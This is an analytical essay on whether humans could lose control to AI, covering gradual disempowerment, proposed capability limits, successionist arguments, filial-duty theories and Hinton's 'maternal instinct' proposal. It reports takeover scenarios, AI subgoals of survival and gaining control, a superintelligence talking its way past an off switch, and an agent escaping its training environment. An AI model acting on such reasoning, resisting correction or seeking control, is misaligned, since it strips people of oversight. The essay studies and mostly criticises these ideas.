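1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
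3. If AI replaces people in that work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to correct the others.
6. So people could eventually lose any real influence over their future, perhaps permanently.

A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Even a dictator therefore has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and content enough not to refuse. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, AI ran the ministries and machines fought the wars, the dictator would lose that reason. A democracy might go on holding elections, but its government would lose much less by ignoring the result. Strikes would also lose most of their force as labour's share of the economy shrank.

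The fifth step is meant to answer the objection that one system can restrain another, as governments now restrain companies. A government can restrain companies on the public's behalf only while the public has influence over it, and companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to gain influence over it too.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about institutions such as property rights. Without enforcement, they are sure to protect people from a powerful AI only while

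dependence on people + cost of conflict > share people need.

The two terms on the left are how much the AI depends on people and how much it would lose by fighting them. Laws that still bound the AI after that would also protect people, but somebody would have to enforce them. In the paper's words, "binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer." The reasoning assumes the AI wants the resources people have, so it does not apply to an AI that wants people to keep them.

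#### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that people would still own things. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but the income would go to AI's human owners. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AIs kept for themselves. The essay also questions how presidents and heads of AI companies would lose control of aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what they want, since they could ask it whether they were about to lose power. It concludes that power would probably end up with a small group of people, and guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to aligned AI.

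This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose the directing role, but it offers little comfort to anyone outside the small group. It also assumes that formal power brings real power, which isn't always true. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the rates. A president who signs whatever an AI drafts could end up in a similar position.

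However, English kings lost their power partly through violent conflict, as Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed. Jedlička (2026) argues more generally, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest movements and political backlash. He expects serious conflict to begin before the most powerful AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming.

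Resistance seems likely, but it will work best if it comes early, since a strike against automation puts pressure on employers only while they still need the strikers. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has proposed measures that would help people act in time. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* lists them as tracking AI's influence, regulating AI, strengthening people's ability to organise, and learning how to steer civilisation.

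It may also be hard to see when the process has begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If the AI shapes what such a team produces, the results may not reflect the values of its human members, even though a person appears to be in charge. The team could still win the work if it is efficient.

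*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so they might get more of what they want by letting an aligned AI decide. This could plausibly produce better results, but a person can want to take part in running their town even if it would run better without them, and by Estlund's argument they have some right to do so.

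### Limits on how capable AI may become

If people cannot direct an AI far beyond their understanding, they could refuse to build it until they can. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed shared limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their reason resembles Conitzer's. They write that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

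*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal for AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

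OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

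A limit on perplexity might be easy to get around, because companies also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. A company that had reached the limit could use these rewards to make its model a much better hacker or negotiator without lowering its perplexity.

Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This is a harsh but fair description of the rules so far.

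Companies have already shown some restraint. OpenAI says it stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had escaped from its closed training environment. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

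These pauses are short, and a company that stops alone risks falling behind its rivals, so Altman and Brockman want shared rules. Governments could enforce such rules while they still control the companies and data centres involved. But each time the limit rose, people would have to judge the safeguards on a system they understood less well than the last one, and they would probably need AI to help.

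## Humans as parents of a more capable successor

The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would keep people in charge for longer. Others in the field think people should prepare to hand over control instead, and they often compare AI to a child. Parents willingly raise children who may surpass them. Most are pleased if their children do, and most keep a place in the family afterwards.

Comparing humans to parents can support two conclusions. One is that humans should step aside gladly, as a shopkeeper might when her daughter is ready to run the shop. The other is that AI would owe its makers a continuing place in the world, because grown children owe something to their parents. Each conclusion needs its own argument, because a shopkeeper might retire happily and never hear from her daughter again, or refuse to retire and still deserve a visit.

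### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known comparison of humans to parents of AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In extracts on organism.earth, he predicts that humanity's "own artificial progeny" will usurp it. Machines still needed the "parental care" of a newborn, he wrote, but they would eventually maintain, copy and improve themselves. Human culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human genes.

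Moravec explained how this might happen in *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 interview with him for Wired. He expected robots to do every job better than people by around 2040, while taxes on automated companies funded a pension for everyone from birth. Some companies would move their research into space. If one of them went bankrupt, its robots would carry on without supervision, compete with each other and evolve far beyond the robots on Earth. Eventually the robots in space would want Earth for their own purposes. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

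Moravec refused to call the replacement of humans by robots a demise. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But parents die whether or not they have children, whereas the people in Moravec's story disappear because the robots have another use for the Earth.

Moravec also expected the robots to be curious about people, as we are about how life began, and perhaps even to re-create human civilisation in a simulation. This would give humans some standing as creators, but the robots could be curious about their ancestors without looking after them.

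Platt adds that robots should keep many human values, because they would develop from our programming as a child develops from its parents' DNA. Moravec's own scenario makes this doubtful, because the robots that take over have been through a long competition in space, and human values would survive only if they helped the robots compete.

### Sutton's four-part argument

A successor is an AI, or a population of AIs, that takes over humanity's leading place in the world. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that some form of succession is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a four-part argument:

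1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to people whom AI has augmented. If our grandchildren used AI to think faster and stayed in charge, he would count that as succession, though many people would call it the future of humanity.

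The lack of a world government makes it hard to stop AI development, but not impossible. Countries that agreed on little else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI offers far more money and military power than those chemicals did, so an agreement would be much harder to reach. Still, Sutton's argument depends on every such attempt failing, and his first premise does not show that they all will.

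The fourth premise is not obviously true among people, since prime ministers and billionaires are rarely the cleverest people in their countries. It is more plausible when the gap is as large as the one between species. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who debated with Sutton in 2023, as saying there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Our own ancestors seem to be a counterexample. Bernard Williams notes in *The Human Prejudice* that the other human-like species have disappeared, "probably with our assistance".

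### From inevitable to good

People can think succession is inevitable without welcoming it, as most people do with death. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at one of the large companies and expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence, and he fears extinction more than AI rule. He may be wrong about the options, but his view is consistent.

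Sutton considers succession inevitable, but he told Patel that it could turn out well or badly, and he gave reasons other than its inevitability for thinking positively about it. In his view, building a mind would be a triumph because people have tried to understand their own for thousands of years. He also thinks it would open a new stage in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Designed minds could understand and redesign themselves, whereas living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. He also called the current situation "pretty bad", which makes him open to change, and said humanity's track record is "far from perfect", though it may be the best there has been.

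An achievement can deserve pride without being a reason to hand over power. The physicists who worked out how to split the atom could be proud of their physics and still dread what governments would do with it. Unhappiness with the present is also a weak reason, because a successor could make things worse. Patel pointed out that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

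Sutton also wants change to be voluntary, which fits badly with his four-part argument. If succession will happen because nobody can prevent it, it will happen to people who object as well as to those who agree. Moravec's position has the same difficulty. He told Platt that progress, like evolution, is "inflicted on people", but also that the free market would leave them a choice, since they could decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot and whether to upgrade it. But people can choose to buy a housecleaning robot without agreeing to succession.

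Sutton warned people against feeling entitled to control the future because they were here first. He suggested that they concentrate on their own lives and families, over which they have much more control. That is sensible advice for now, but after an AI takeover people might lose control over those things too. Wanting a say in one's own town is also a much smaller claim than wanting to control the future.

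### Faggella's worthy successor

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for more capable AI to replace humanity. Its most active promoter is Daniel Faggella. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* identifies him as the founder of Emerj, the firm that asked researchers whether humans would matter after the singularity. The notes to his podcast interview *Richard Ngo* say he wants to explore which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He calls such an intelligence a "worthy successor".

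About 100 people attended a symposium Faggella held on the idea in 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). The symposium's premise was that AI may become so superior, morally as well as intellectually, that it should guide the future of life on Earth.

Faggella would consider it a failure if an unworthy AI seized power, so his view depends on what makes a successor worthy. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) writes that Faggella's answer is "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. A standard that vague is hard to apply to an AI. The astronomer Martin Rees proposes a clearer condition in *Martin Rees*, an interview with Faggella. According to its full title, "we should step aside" if AIs are conscious.

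Consciousness does seem necessary, because if the successor felt nothing, there would be nobody to enjoy the future that humans had given up. But it is not sufficient, because a conscious AI could be cruel. We might also be unable to tell whether an AI was conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) point out in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that serious views of consciousness range from the view that everything has it to the view that only adult humans do, in their more reflective moments. With so little agreement, people could step aside for machines that feel nothing.

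Even if an AI were conscious and kind, that would not obviously give people a reason to leave. It would deserve moral consideration, but so do humans, and a family can normally gain a member without losing one. Faggella's argument also requires that the future would go better with AI in charge than with humans and AI sharing it.

Some people want ordinary humans to be replaced, but not by AI. Émile P. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term "AI successionism" obscures this view. According to Torres, many in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but hope that transformed versions of themselves, such as minds uploaded to computers, will replace ordinary humans. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need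 to think about having children biologically. People who hope to transform themselves expect to be the successors, so they are not planning to step aside as parents do.

Elon Musk's position is less clear. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an October post in which Musk said that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

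### From descent to shared values

Parents often find it easier to accept their own deaths because their children will carry on what they cared about. Successionists hope that AI can offer humanity the same comfort:

1. AI will descend from us.
2. Our descendants carry on what we value.
3. So AI will carry on what we value.

The first premise, that AI descends from humans, is reasonable, since people design AI and train it on human writing. The second, that descendants advance what their ancestors care about, is false as a general rule, since humans descend from fish but have done little for what fish care about.

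Patel made a similar point about human descendants, saying that although Nazis were human, anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis should worry about handing power to them. Sutton had suggested that we can choose whether to see AIs as "our offspring" and celebrate their achievements. People can choose to see AIs this way, but doing so would not make the AIs any kinder.

Parents can expect their children to share many of their values because children are born with much the same emotions and needs as their parents, and then spend years among people who correct them when they hit a sibling. An AI may learn a great deal about human values from books without acquiring them. Its developers may be able to give it good values deliberately, and could in principle choose its character far more precisely than any parent can. If so, their success in doing this would be the reason to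 trust it, and its descent from humanity would add very little.

Parents' values also cannot always be separated from the people they love. Suppose a stranger offered a father a cleverer, kinder and happier daughter in exchange for the one he has. He would be horrified, even if the new girl had more of everything he admires in a child, because part of what he values is his particular daughter. Similarly, if the people we love were gone, a successor with every quality we admire would not carry on everything we value.

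### Williams on taking the human side

Successionists often reply that preferring humans is a prejudice, like preferring one's own race. Williams, writing about animals, rejected this charge. He argued that people who make it assume that anyone who favours humans must think humans are more important from the point of view of the universe. But the universe has no point of view. When we favour human beings, we need only mean that they are "more important to us".

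This undermines one of Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession, that it would be a major transition from "the point of view of the universe". If Williams is right, it would be major only to those who care about such transitions.

Williams also thought that racism has a different structure. Racists who have to justify themselves seldom stop at "he's black". They add false claims about intelligence or character, and their case fails when those claims are shown to be false. But "it's a human being" is a reason by itself. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking whether they are rational or self-aware.

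Williams tested this loyalty with a thought experiment that now reads like a description of a worthy successor. Fair-minded, benevolent aliens arrive who have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our culture. They might conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Some humans would side with the aliens on principle and others would resist. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left to ask.

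A successionist can accept all of this and still care more about intelligence than about human beings, and Williams has no way to prove him wrong. But he can no longer say that everybody else is making a mistake, because he too is describing what matters to him. Most people do not share his preference, so it is a poor basis for deciding their future.

Williams did not convince Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, among other philosophers. Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against Savulescu's complaints that he underestimated how similar speciesism is to racism and ignored how arbitrary species membership is. Schwitzgebel and Garza support the complaint about arbitrariness by imagining that some of our neighbours, who think and feel as we do, turn out to have artificial brains without ever having known it. They argue that treating these neighbours as less important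 after the discovery would be a cruel mistake.

They are right about the neighbours, but people can be loyal to humans without demoting anyone else. A mother who saves her own child first need not think that other children have fewer rights. *Why I am not a successionist* defends a preference for humans on similar grounds, comparing it to preferring one's relatives to strangers with the same traits. Such partiality gives people a reason not to step aside, but it doesn't permit them to mistreat AI.

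Sutton could answer that partiality towards family also favours AI, if we choose to regard it as our offspring. AI would then resemble an adopted child. But humanity already has about two billion children, and parents who adopt do not make their other children leave home.

### The successionists' replies

Utilitarians, who think we should produce as much welfare as possible, have a different argument for succession. Schwitzgebel and Garza adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If an AI got a hundred units of pleasure from every cookie and a human got one, maximising pleasure would mean giving the AI all the cookies. On a larger scale, it could mean replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing but bliss.

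Most philosophers reject such a simple theory. One alternative is that all beings above a certain level of rationality count equally. That would protect people from a happier or cleverer AI, but it creates a problem when AIs can copy themselves. An AI could split into a million copies the day before an election, cast a million votes, and merge again afterwards.

Forethought, a research group, has published several replies to the worry that AIs pursuing what is good would create a future alien to human values. One is that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway. This is a serious point, since a medieval bishop would be appalled by much of modern Europe. But each generation helped bring up the next, and most of the changes happened because people came to prefer them, a process that a handover to AIs would cut short.

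Another reply is that the future under human control may be a great disappointment, so handing over control only has to turn out better than that. This is the right comparison, but it is very hard to make reliably, and a handover may be impossible to reverse. Forethought also suggests a compromise, in which present human values govern our region of space while AI produces as much value as possible far away. That should appeal to anyone who wants both a human future and a magnificent one. But AI would have to keep the bargain long after people had lost any means of enforcing it.

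Support for some kind of handover may be fairly common in the field. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours giving control to AI. Amodei had just denied that he or Anthropic did. The article also says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Anyone who handed the world to AI would be deciding on behalf of everyone else, unlike a couple who decide to have a baby.

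### Theories of what children owe their parents

Suppose that succession happens anyway, and people want to know whether their successor would owe them a place. Filial duty is what grown children owe their parents because they are their parents. Its basis is surprisingly hard to explain. Children never agreed to the relationship, could not refuse what their parents gave them, and mostly received things that parents have a duty to provide. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* compares five theories:

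| Theory | What creates the duty | What the child owes |
|---|---|---|
| **Debt** | The resources that parents invested | Repayment, whatever the parents need |
| **Friendship** (Jane English) | A loving and voluntary relationship | What friends do for each other |
| **Gratitude** (Fred Berger, Claudia Card) | The parents' wish to benefit the child | A fitting expression of thanks |
| **Special goods** (Simon Keller) | Goods that parent and child can get only from each other | Special goods that the parent needs and the child can provide |
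| **Gratitude for special goods** (Brynn Welch) | Gratitude for those goods | The same, if it does not undermine mutual respect |

Applying these theories to AI assumes that an AI's life can go well or badly for it, because three of them are about benefits and one is about friendship. The debt theory could perhaps do without this assumption. The harder problem is that companies mostly build AI to benefit themselves and their customers rather than the AI.

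#### Debt

An AI receives its existence, training and electricity from a company at great expense, but the company expects to get its money back. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $1.5 billion after running costs. On the debt theory, it has repaid the company and owes nothing more, and the company might even owe it the difference.

It is also unclear to whom the AI would owe this debt. Shareholders invested deliberately, whereas most of humanity contributed, if at all, by writing text that ended up in the training data. A nurse who has never posted anything online would have a very weak claim. A debt also does not grow when the creditor is in need, so an AI that had repaid its debt could let people starve without breaching this duty.

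Few philosophers accept the debt theory even for human families. Jane English thought that it confuses favours with what people do out of love. She argued that a daughter owes her parents the money for university if she asked them to pay, but not if she accepted their offer. By that reasoning, an AI would not owe humans for creating it, because it could not have asked to be created.

Jan Narveson thinks that children should repay their parents because repayment makes it sensible for people to invest in children. An AI that wanted humans to keep building AIs would have the same reason to treat its makers well. That reason would disappear once AIs could build their own successors.

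#### Gratitude

For Berger, gratitude is a response to someone's wish to help us, so the motive matters more than the size of the gift. If parents give their child many advantages purely to protect the family's social position, he argues, the child may feel grateful but does not owe them gratitude. By the same reasoning, a model would not owe gratitude to a company that improves it only to attract customers.

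However, Berger's exception covers only parents who act exclusively for themselves, and motives are usually mixed. Some developers may come to care about their systems' welfare. Parents also earn gratitude for providing food and shelter out of concern for the child, even though they had a duty to provide them. So AI could owe its makers gratitude if they acted for its sake, but not if they benefited it only by accident.

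Even then, the duty of gratitude might not require much. A benefactor has no right to demand gratitude, and gratitude cannot require anyone to give up control of their own life. Welch objects that the theory does not say whether a grateful child should send flowers or pay for expensive medical care. Applied to humanity, it would leave open whether AI should build us a monument or let us keep the Earth.

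#### Friendship

On English's theory, what people owe depends on how close they are now, what they need and what they are able to give. A rich AI with human friends in trouble would therefore owe them a lot. But the friendship has to be voluntary, and a system that its owner can sell or delete cannot freely choose its friends. People would probably have to give AI some independence before a relationship with it could count as friendship.

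Friendships also end. Keller objects that, on this theory, a son could excuse himself from looking after his parents by saying they had grown apart. He thinks people are "stuck with" filial duties in a way they are not stuck with friends. English accepts that the duty ends with the relationship. If she is right, humans could lose their place simply because AI had outgrown their company, which is what people who worry about obsolescence fear.

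### What people could give that nobody else could

Keller's theory looks more promising for humans, because it responds to the parents' needs and does not depend on how much they spent. A special good makes someone's life better and is available from nobody else, or almost nobody. On his theory, a grown child ought to provide a special good if three conditions hold:

1. The parent needs it.
2. The parent has given the child special goods, or still does.
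3. The child is able to provide it.

A powerful AI would easily meet the third condition. The more helpless people had become, the more likely they would be to need something that only AI could provide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that long-term care becomes a special good in a society where elderly people can get it only from their children. In the same way, medicine from an AI would be a special good if people no longer knew how to run a hospital, so the AI would owe people more as they came to depend on it more.

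The second condition is harder to satisfy. Human culture is the best candidate, since almost everything that today's models know comes from people and nothing else on Earth could have taught it to them. Keller's condition allows for goods that parents gave in the past, so human culture might satisfy it for the first generations of AIs, but later AIs could learn the same things from earlier ones.

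Parents can also tell a child things that nobody else remembers, such as what the child was like at age three. An AI could learn about its own training from records, which would probably be more complete than any engineer's memory.

People could still give AI their consent. A superintelligent AI might be able to take over the world unaided, but neither it nor any other AI could consent to its rule on people's behalf. The same is true of forgiveness and of its makers' approval. These goods depend on who gives them, like a grandmother's presence at a birthday party, so greater ability does not help anyone else provide them.

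Consent would improve an AI's life only if the AI cared about ruling with people's agreement, and an AI that cared very much would probably treat people well anyway. The argument could still matter for an AI that had some concern for its makers but had not decided how much to do for them.

Keller also says that the duty arises within a reciprocal relationship, but Welch doubts that Keller can make sense of this. If both sides have to keep benefiting, a daughter would owe nothing to a mother with severe dementia who can no longer give her anything, which seems callous. Under the same rule, a superintelligence would owe humans nothing if they had nothing left to offer it. If past benefits are enough, the theory cannot easily explain why parents who unreasonably disown a child should have a weaker claim.

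Welch's solution combines Keller's theory with gratitude. The mother with dementia keeps her claim because she deserves it, and the father who disowned his son may lose his claim. Welch asks more of children than Keller does in one respect, since a child who could put herself in a position to help must do so. But parents lose their claim if they provided everything expecting repayment, or came to treat the child merely as a means to an end. Many of today's AI companies would fail that test, and it is doubtful whether the rest of humanity could make a separate claim.

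### What creators owe to what they create

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that the maker of an AI with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering would owe it more than it owed the maker. Suppose you build such a robot for $1,000 and it costs $10 a month to maintain. After two years you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects, you call it ungrateful, because without you it would never have lived.

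Schwitzgebel and Garza compare a maker who ends a robot's life with a couple, Ana and Vijay, who give their son eight happy years and then kill him painlessly because they want to buy a boat. The couple would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, but that obviously doesn't excuse killing him. A child may owe its existence to its parents, but that doesn't entitle them to end its life, and Schwitzgebel and Garza see no reason why it would entitle a robot's maker to do so.

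They go further and argue that we would owe such an AI more than we owe a human stranger, because its makers would be responsible for its existence and usually for its character. Its makers might be able to set its normal level of happiness, or decide whether it was likely to find meaningful work and good company. Someone who runs a simulated world of conscious AIs would have a god's powers in it, and therefore something like a god's responsibilities.

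None of this shows that the AI would owe its makers anything in return, but makers who did their part would be much more likely to deserve gratitude. Schwitzgebel and Garza begin with a passage from *Frankenstein* in which the monster offers to be "mild and docile" if his creator also meets his own obligations. Frankenstein abandoned him, so by Berger's standard the monster had little to be grateful for.

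Good parents also let their children become independent, and Sutton thinks people should be willing to let some AIs do the same. In the 2023 discussion that Rifat describes, he said that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that people might come to treat some of them as citizens. He excluded systems such as self-driving cars. He also argued that AI's goals need not match ours perfectly, because people with different goals manage to live together.

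Parents usually grant independence in stages. A teenager who drives carefully on quiet roads may be allowed to drive into town, then lose that permission after a crash. Raising AI this way would let people check its judgement before trusting it with more, as long as they could still withdraw the independence they had granted. At some point, an AI with real independence would be able to refuse to give it up. Makers who fulfilled their duties to AI might therefore lose the power that had protected their own role.

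### Teaching AI to honour its parents

In *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, the publisher and philanthropist Nicolas Berggruen wants AI's makers to deliberately instil filial piety, the Confucian virtue of reverence for one's parents. Confucius said that people must respect their parents as well as feed them, since they feed their dogs and horses too. Berggruen would extend this respect to the whole human species, so that AI would "venerate us rather than slay us" and sometimes turn to us for wisdom.

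If it worked, this would give people a place whether or not AI owed them one. It would not show that AI had such a duty, because training can also make a system revere someone who does not deserve it. If parents altered their daughter's brain so that she would always admire them and never want to leave home, most of us would think they had wronged her, even if she were happy. They would also fail Welch's test of mutual respect.

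That objection is weaker for AI than for a daughter. A daughter would have had a character of her own if her parents had left her brain alone, but developers have to give an AI some character, so they do nothing wrong by making it kind. But reverence goes beyond kindness, and an AI that revered people might harm them by relying on them for wisdom they did not have.

Patel made a more modest suggestion. Parents should not decide that their son will be president, he said, but they can bring him up to be honest and to refuse to do harm, so that he behaves decently if he ever gets power. Sutton doubted that there are universal values for us to teach. Patel replied that people manage to give their children a good education without settling what true morality is. An AI with the values that Patel describes might protect people because they can suffer, without thinking of them as its parents at all.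 (Geoffrey Hinton's proposal reverses the family roles and makes AI the mother.)

### Where the comparison with parents breaks down

Human parents and children need the same things to live. A daughter who takes over the family farm will keep the well clean because she drinks from it too, and her father benefits even if she never thinks about him. Robots do not need to breathe, as Moravec noted when explaining why their factories would do well in space. An AI could make the Earth uninhabitable for people without making it worse for itself, so people would depend much more on its goodwill than elderly parents do on their children's.

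Children also expect to grow old, and someone who looks after her parents can hope that her own children will follow her example, which helps to keep the custom going. An AI may never become frail, but it could still expect a better AI to replace it. It might then want a rule that makers keep their place, but only if it thought its own successors would follow the rule too.

The generations could also be very short. If each AI took six months to design a better one, there would be twenty generations in ten years. Twenty human generations span about 500 years, and hardly anyone feels a duty to an ancestor from the sixteenth century. The people who built the first of these AIs would still be alive, but they would be about twenty generations removed from the one in charge.

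Schwitzgebel and Garza add that, unlike a child, an AI might be capable of mature judgement from the start. It would then have no long childhood in which its makers looked after it. Much of what children feel for their parents comes from those years, when parents also do much of what earns those feelings.

Perhaps the most important difference is that human parents belong to the same society as their children. A widower whose children never visit can still vote, draw a pension and call the police. He has these rights as a citizen, whether or not his children feel any duty to him. His neighbours are in much the same position and have an interest in protecting him. In a world run by AI, people might have only the AI's sense of duty to rely on.

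Farmers in parts of central Europe faced a smaller version of this problem when they handed over the farm to a son or daughter. Many first signed a contract listing the room, firewood and food they would receive for the rest of their lives. They may have trusted their children completely, but a court could enforce the contract if the children broke it. Humans who wanted similar terms from AI would have to settle them before giving up control, and would need a court that AI could not overrule.

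## Humans in the care of a more capable AI

A farmer could take his son to court for breaking their contract, but Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that anything could hold a superintelligence to such terms. "It will be able to take over if it wants to," he said in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). He concludes that people have to build one that doesn't want to. His model is a mother with her baby, where AI is the mother and humanity is the baby.

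### Hinton's proposal

Hinton made the proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expected any smart AI agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. Both help with almost any other goal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be unable to stop a superintelligence from taking control if it wants to.
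2. So they will be safe only if it cares what happens to them.
3. A baby and its mother are the only known case of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one.
4. The baby succeeds because the mother cares about it.
5. So developers should build AI that cares about people more than it cares about itself.

Hinton contrasts this with the plan he attributes to technology executives, in which AI is a brilliant assistant to a human boss. He prefers the model of a mother because "you can't fire your mother", a line quoted in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026). Hinton thinks an off switch would not work anyway, because a superintelligence could persuade whoever controlled the switch that using it would cut off the electricity and starve the world.

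At Ai4, Hinton admitted that the technical details of his proposal were unclear, according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. When asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really". In Toronto in spring 2026, he called it "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

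In October 2026 Hinton was still warning that almost nobody was working on the problem, according to Fabbretti's *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (2026). In 2025 he had said that an AI mother would not want to rewrite her own code to remove her care, but he later questioned, at a science festival in Tenerife, whether developers could make such care last (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, 2026).

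### What a baby controls

A crying baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it doesn't choose its vaccines, its first language or where the family lives. Its needs shape what its mother does, but it cannot give her different goals, so it has hardly any directing role.

"Control" is therefore a misleading word for what protects the baby. The baby is safe because of how another animal's brain works, and it doesn't have to decide anything. The rabies virus can make a dog bite for the same reason, though it has no intelligence at all. For people to be safe in the same way as the baby, they have to get the AI's motives right while they are building it, since they may not be able to direct it afterwards.

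Hinton seems to accept this. In September 2026 he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). His proposal might keep people alive and happy, but they would lose most of their power to set the goals.

Babies also grow up, and a mother's authority over her child is supposed to end. People would presumably stay less capable than the AI. On a slide in Toronto, Hinton described the AI as helping them realise "their full but rather limited potential". A better comparison, also Hinton's, is a mother who wants her disabled child to do as well as possible even though the child will never be as clever as she is.

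Boran calls the proposal sexist because it assumes that care and self-sacrifice come naturally to women. The wording is open to that complaint, but the argument would be the same with a devoted father.

### Whether anyone could build such a mother

Hinton says that evolution did a great deal to make mothers look after their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. These traits spread because babies whose mothers had them were more likely to survive. AI companies, by contrast, keep the models that customers will pay for, and a model that only seems caring may sell just as well as one that cares.

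The maternal care that evolution produced is also less reliable than Hinton suggests when he calls it unconditional. Hamsters sometimes eat their young, and human parents have abandoned babies in famines.

Hinton argues that an AI would keep caring about humans, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer. This is a good argument, but it applies to every goal, so an AI that cared about the wrong thing would have the same reason to protect that. Developers would therefore have to get the care right before the AI could resist correction.

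Hinton expects that if one AI mother turned against people, the others would restrain her. That might work if different teams had built them in different ways, but if they were copies of one model, they would probably all turn against people.

#### An experiment with thirsty people

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, made an early attempt to build lasting care into an AI, using a tiny artificial world. Here the AI starts as a "child" network. A "mother" network teaches it to look after people and then leaves. The people get thirsty, and the child has two steps to bring them water. It can also earn a reward from a task of its own. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to spend a step replacing it.

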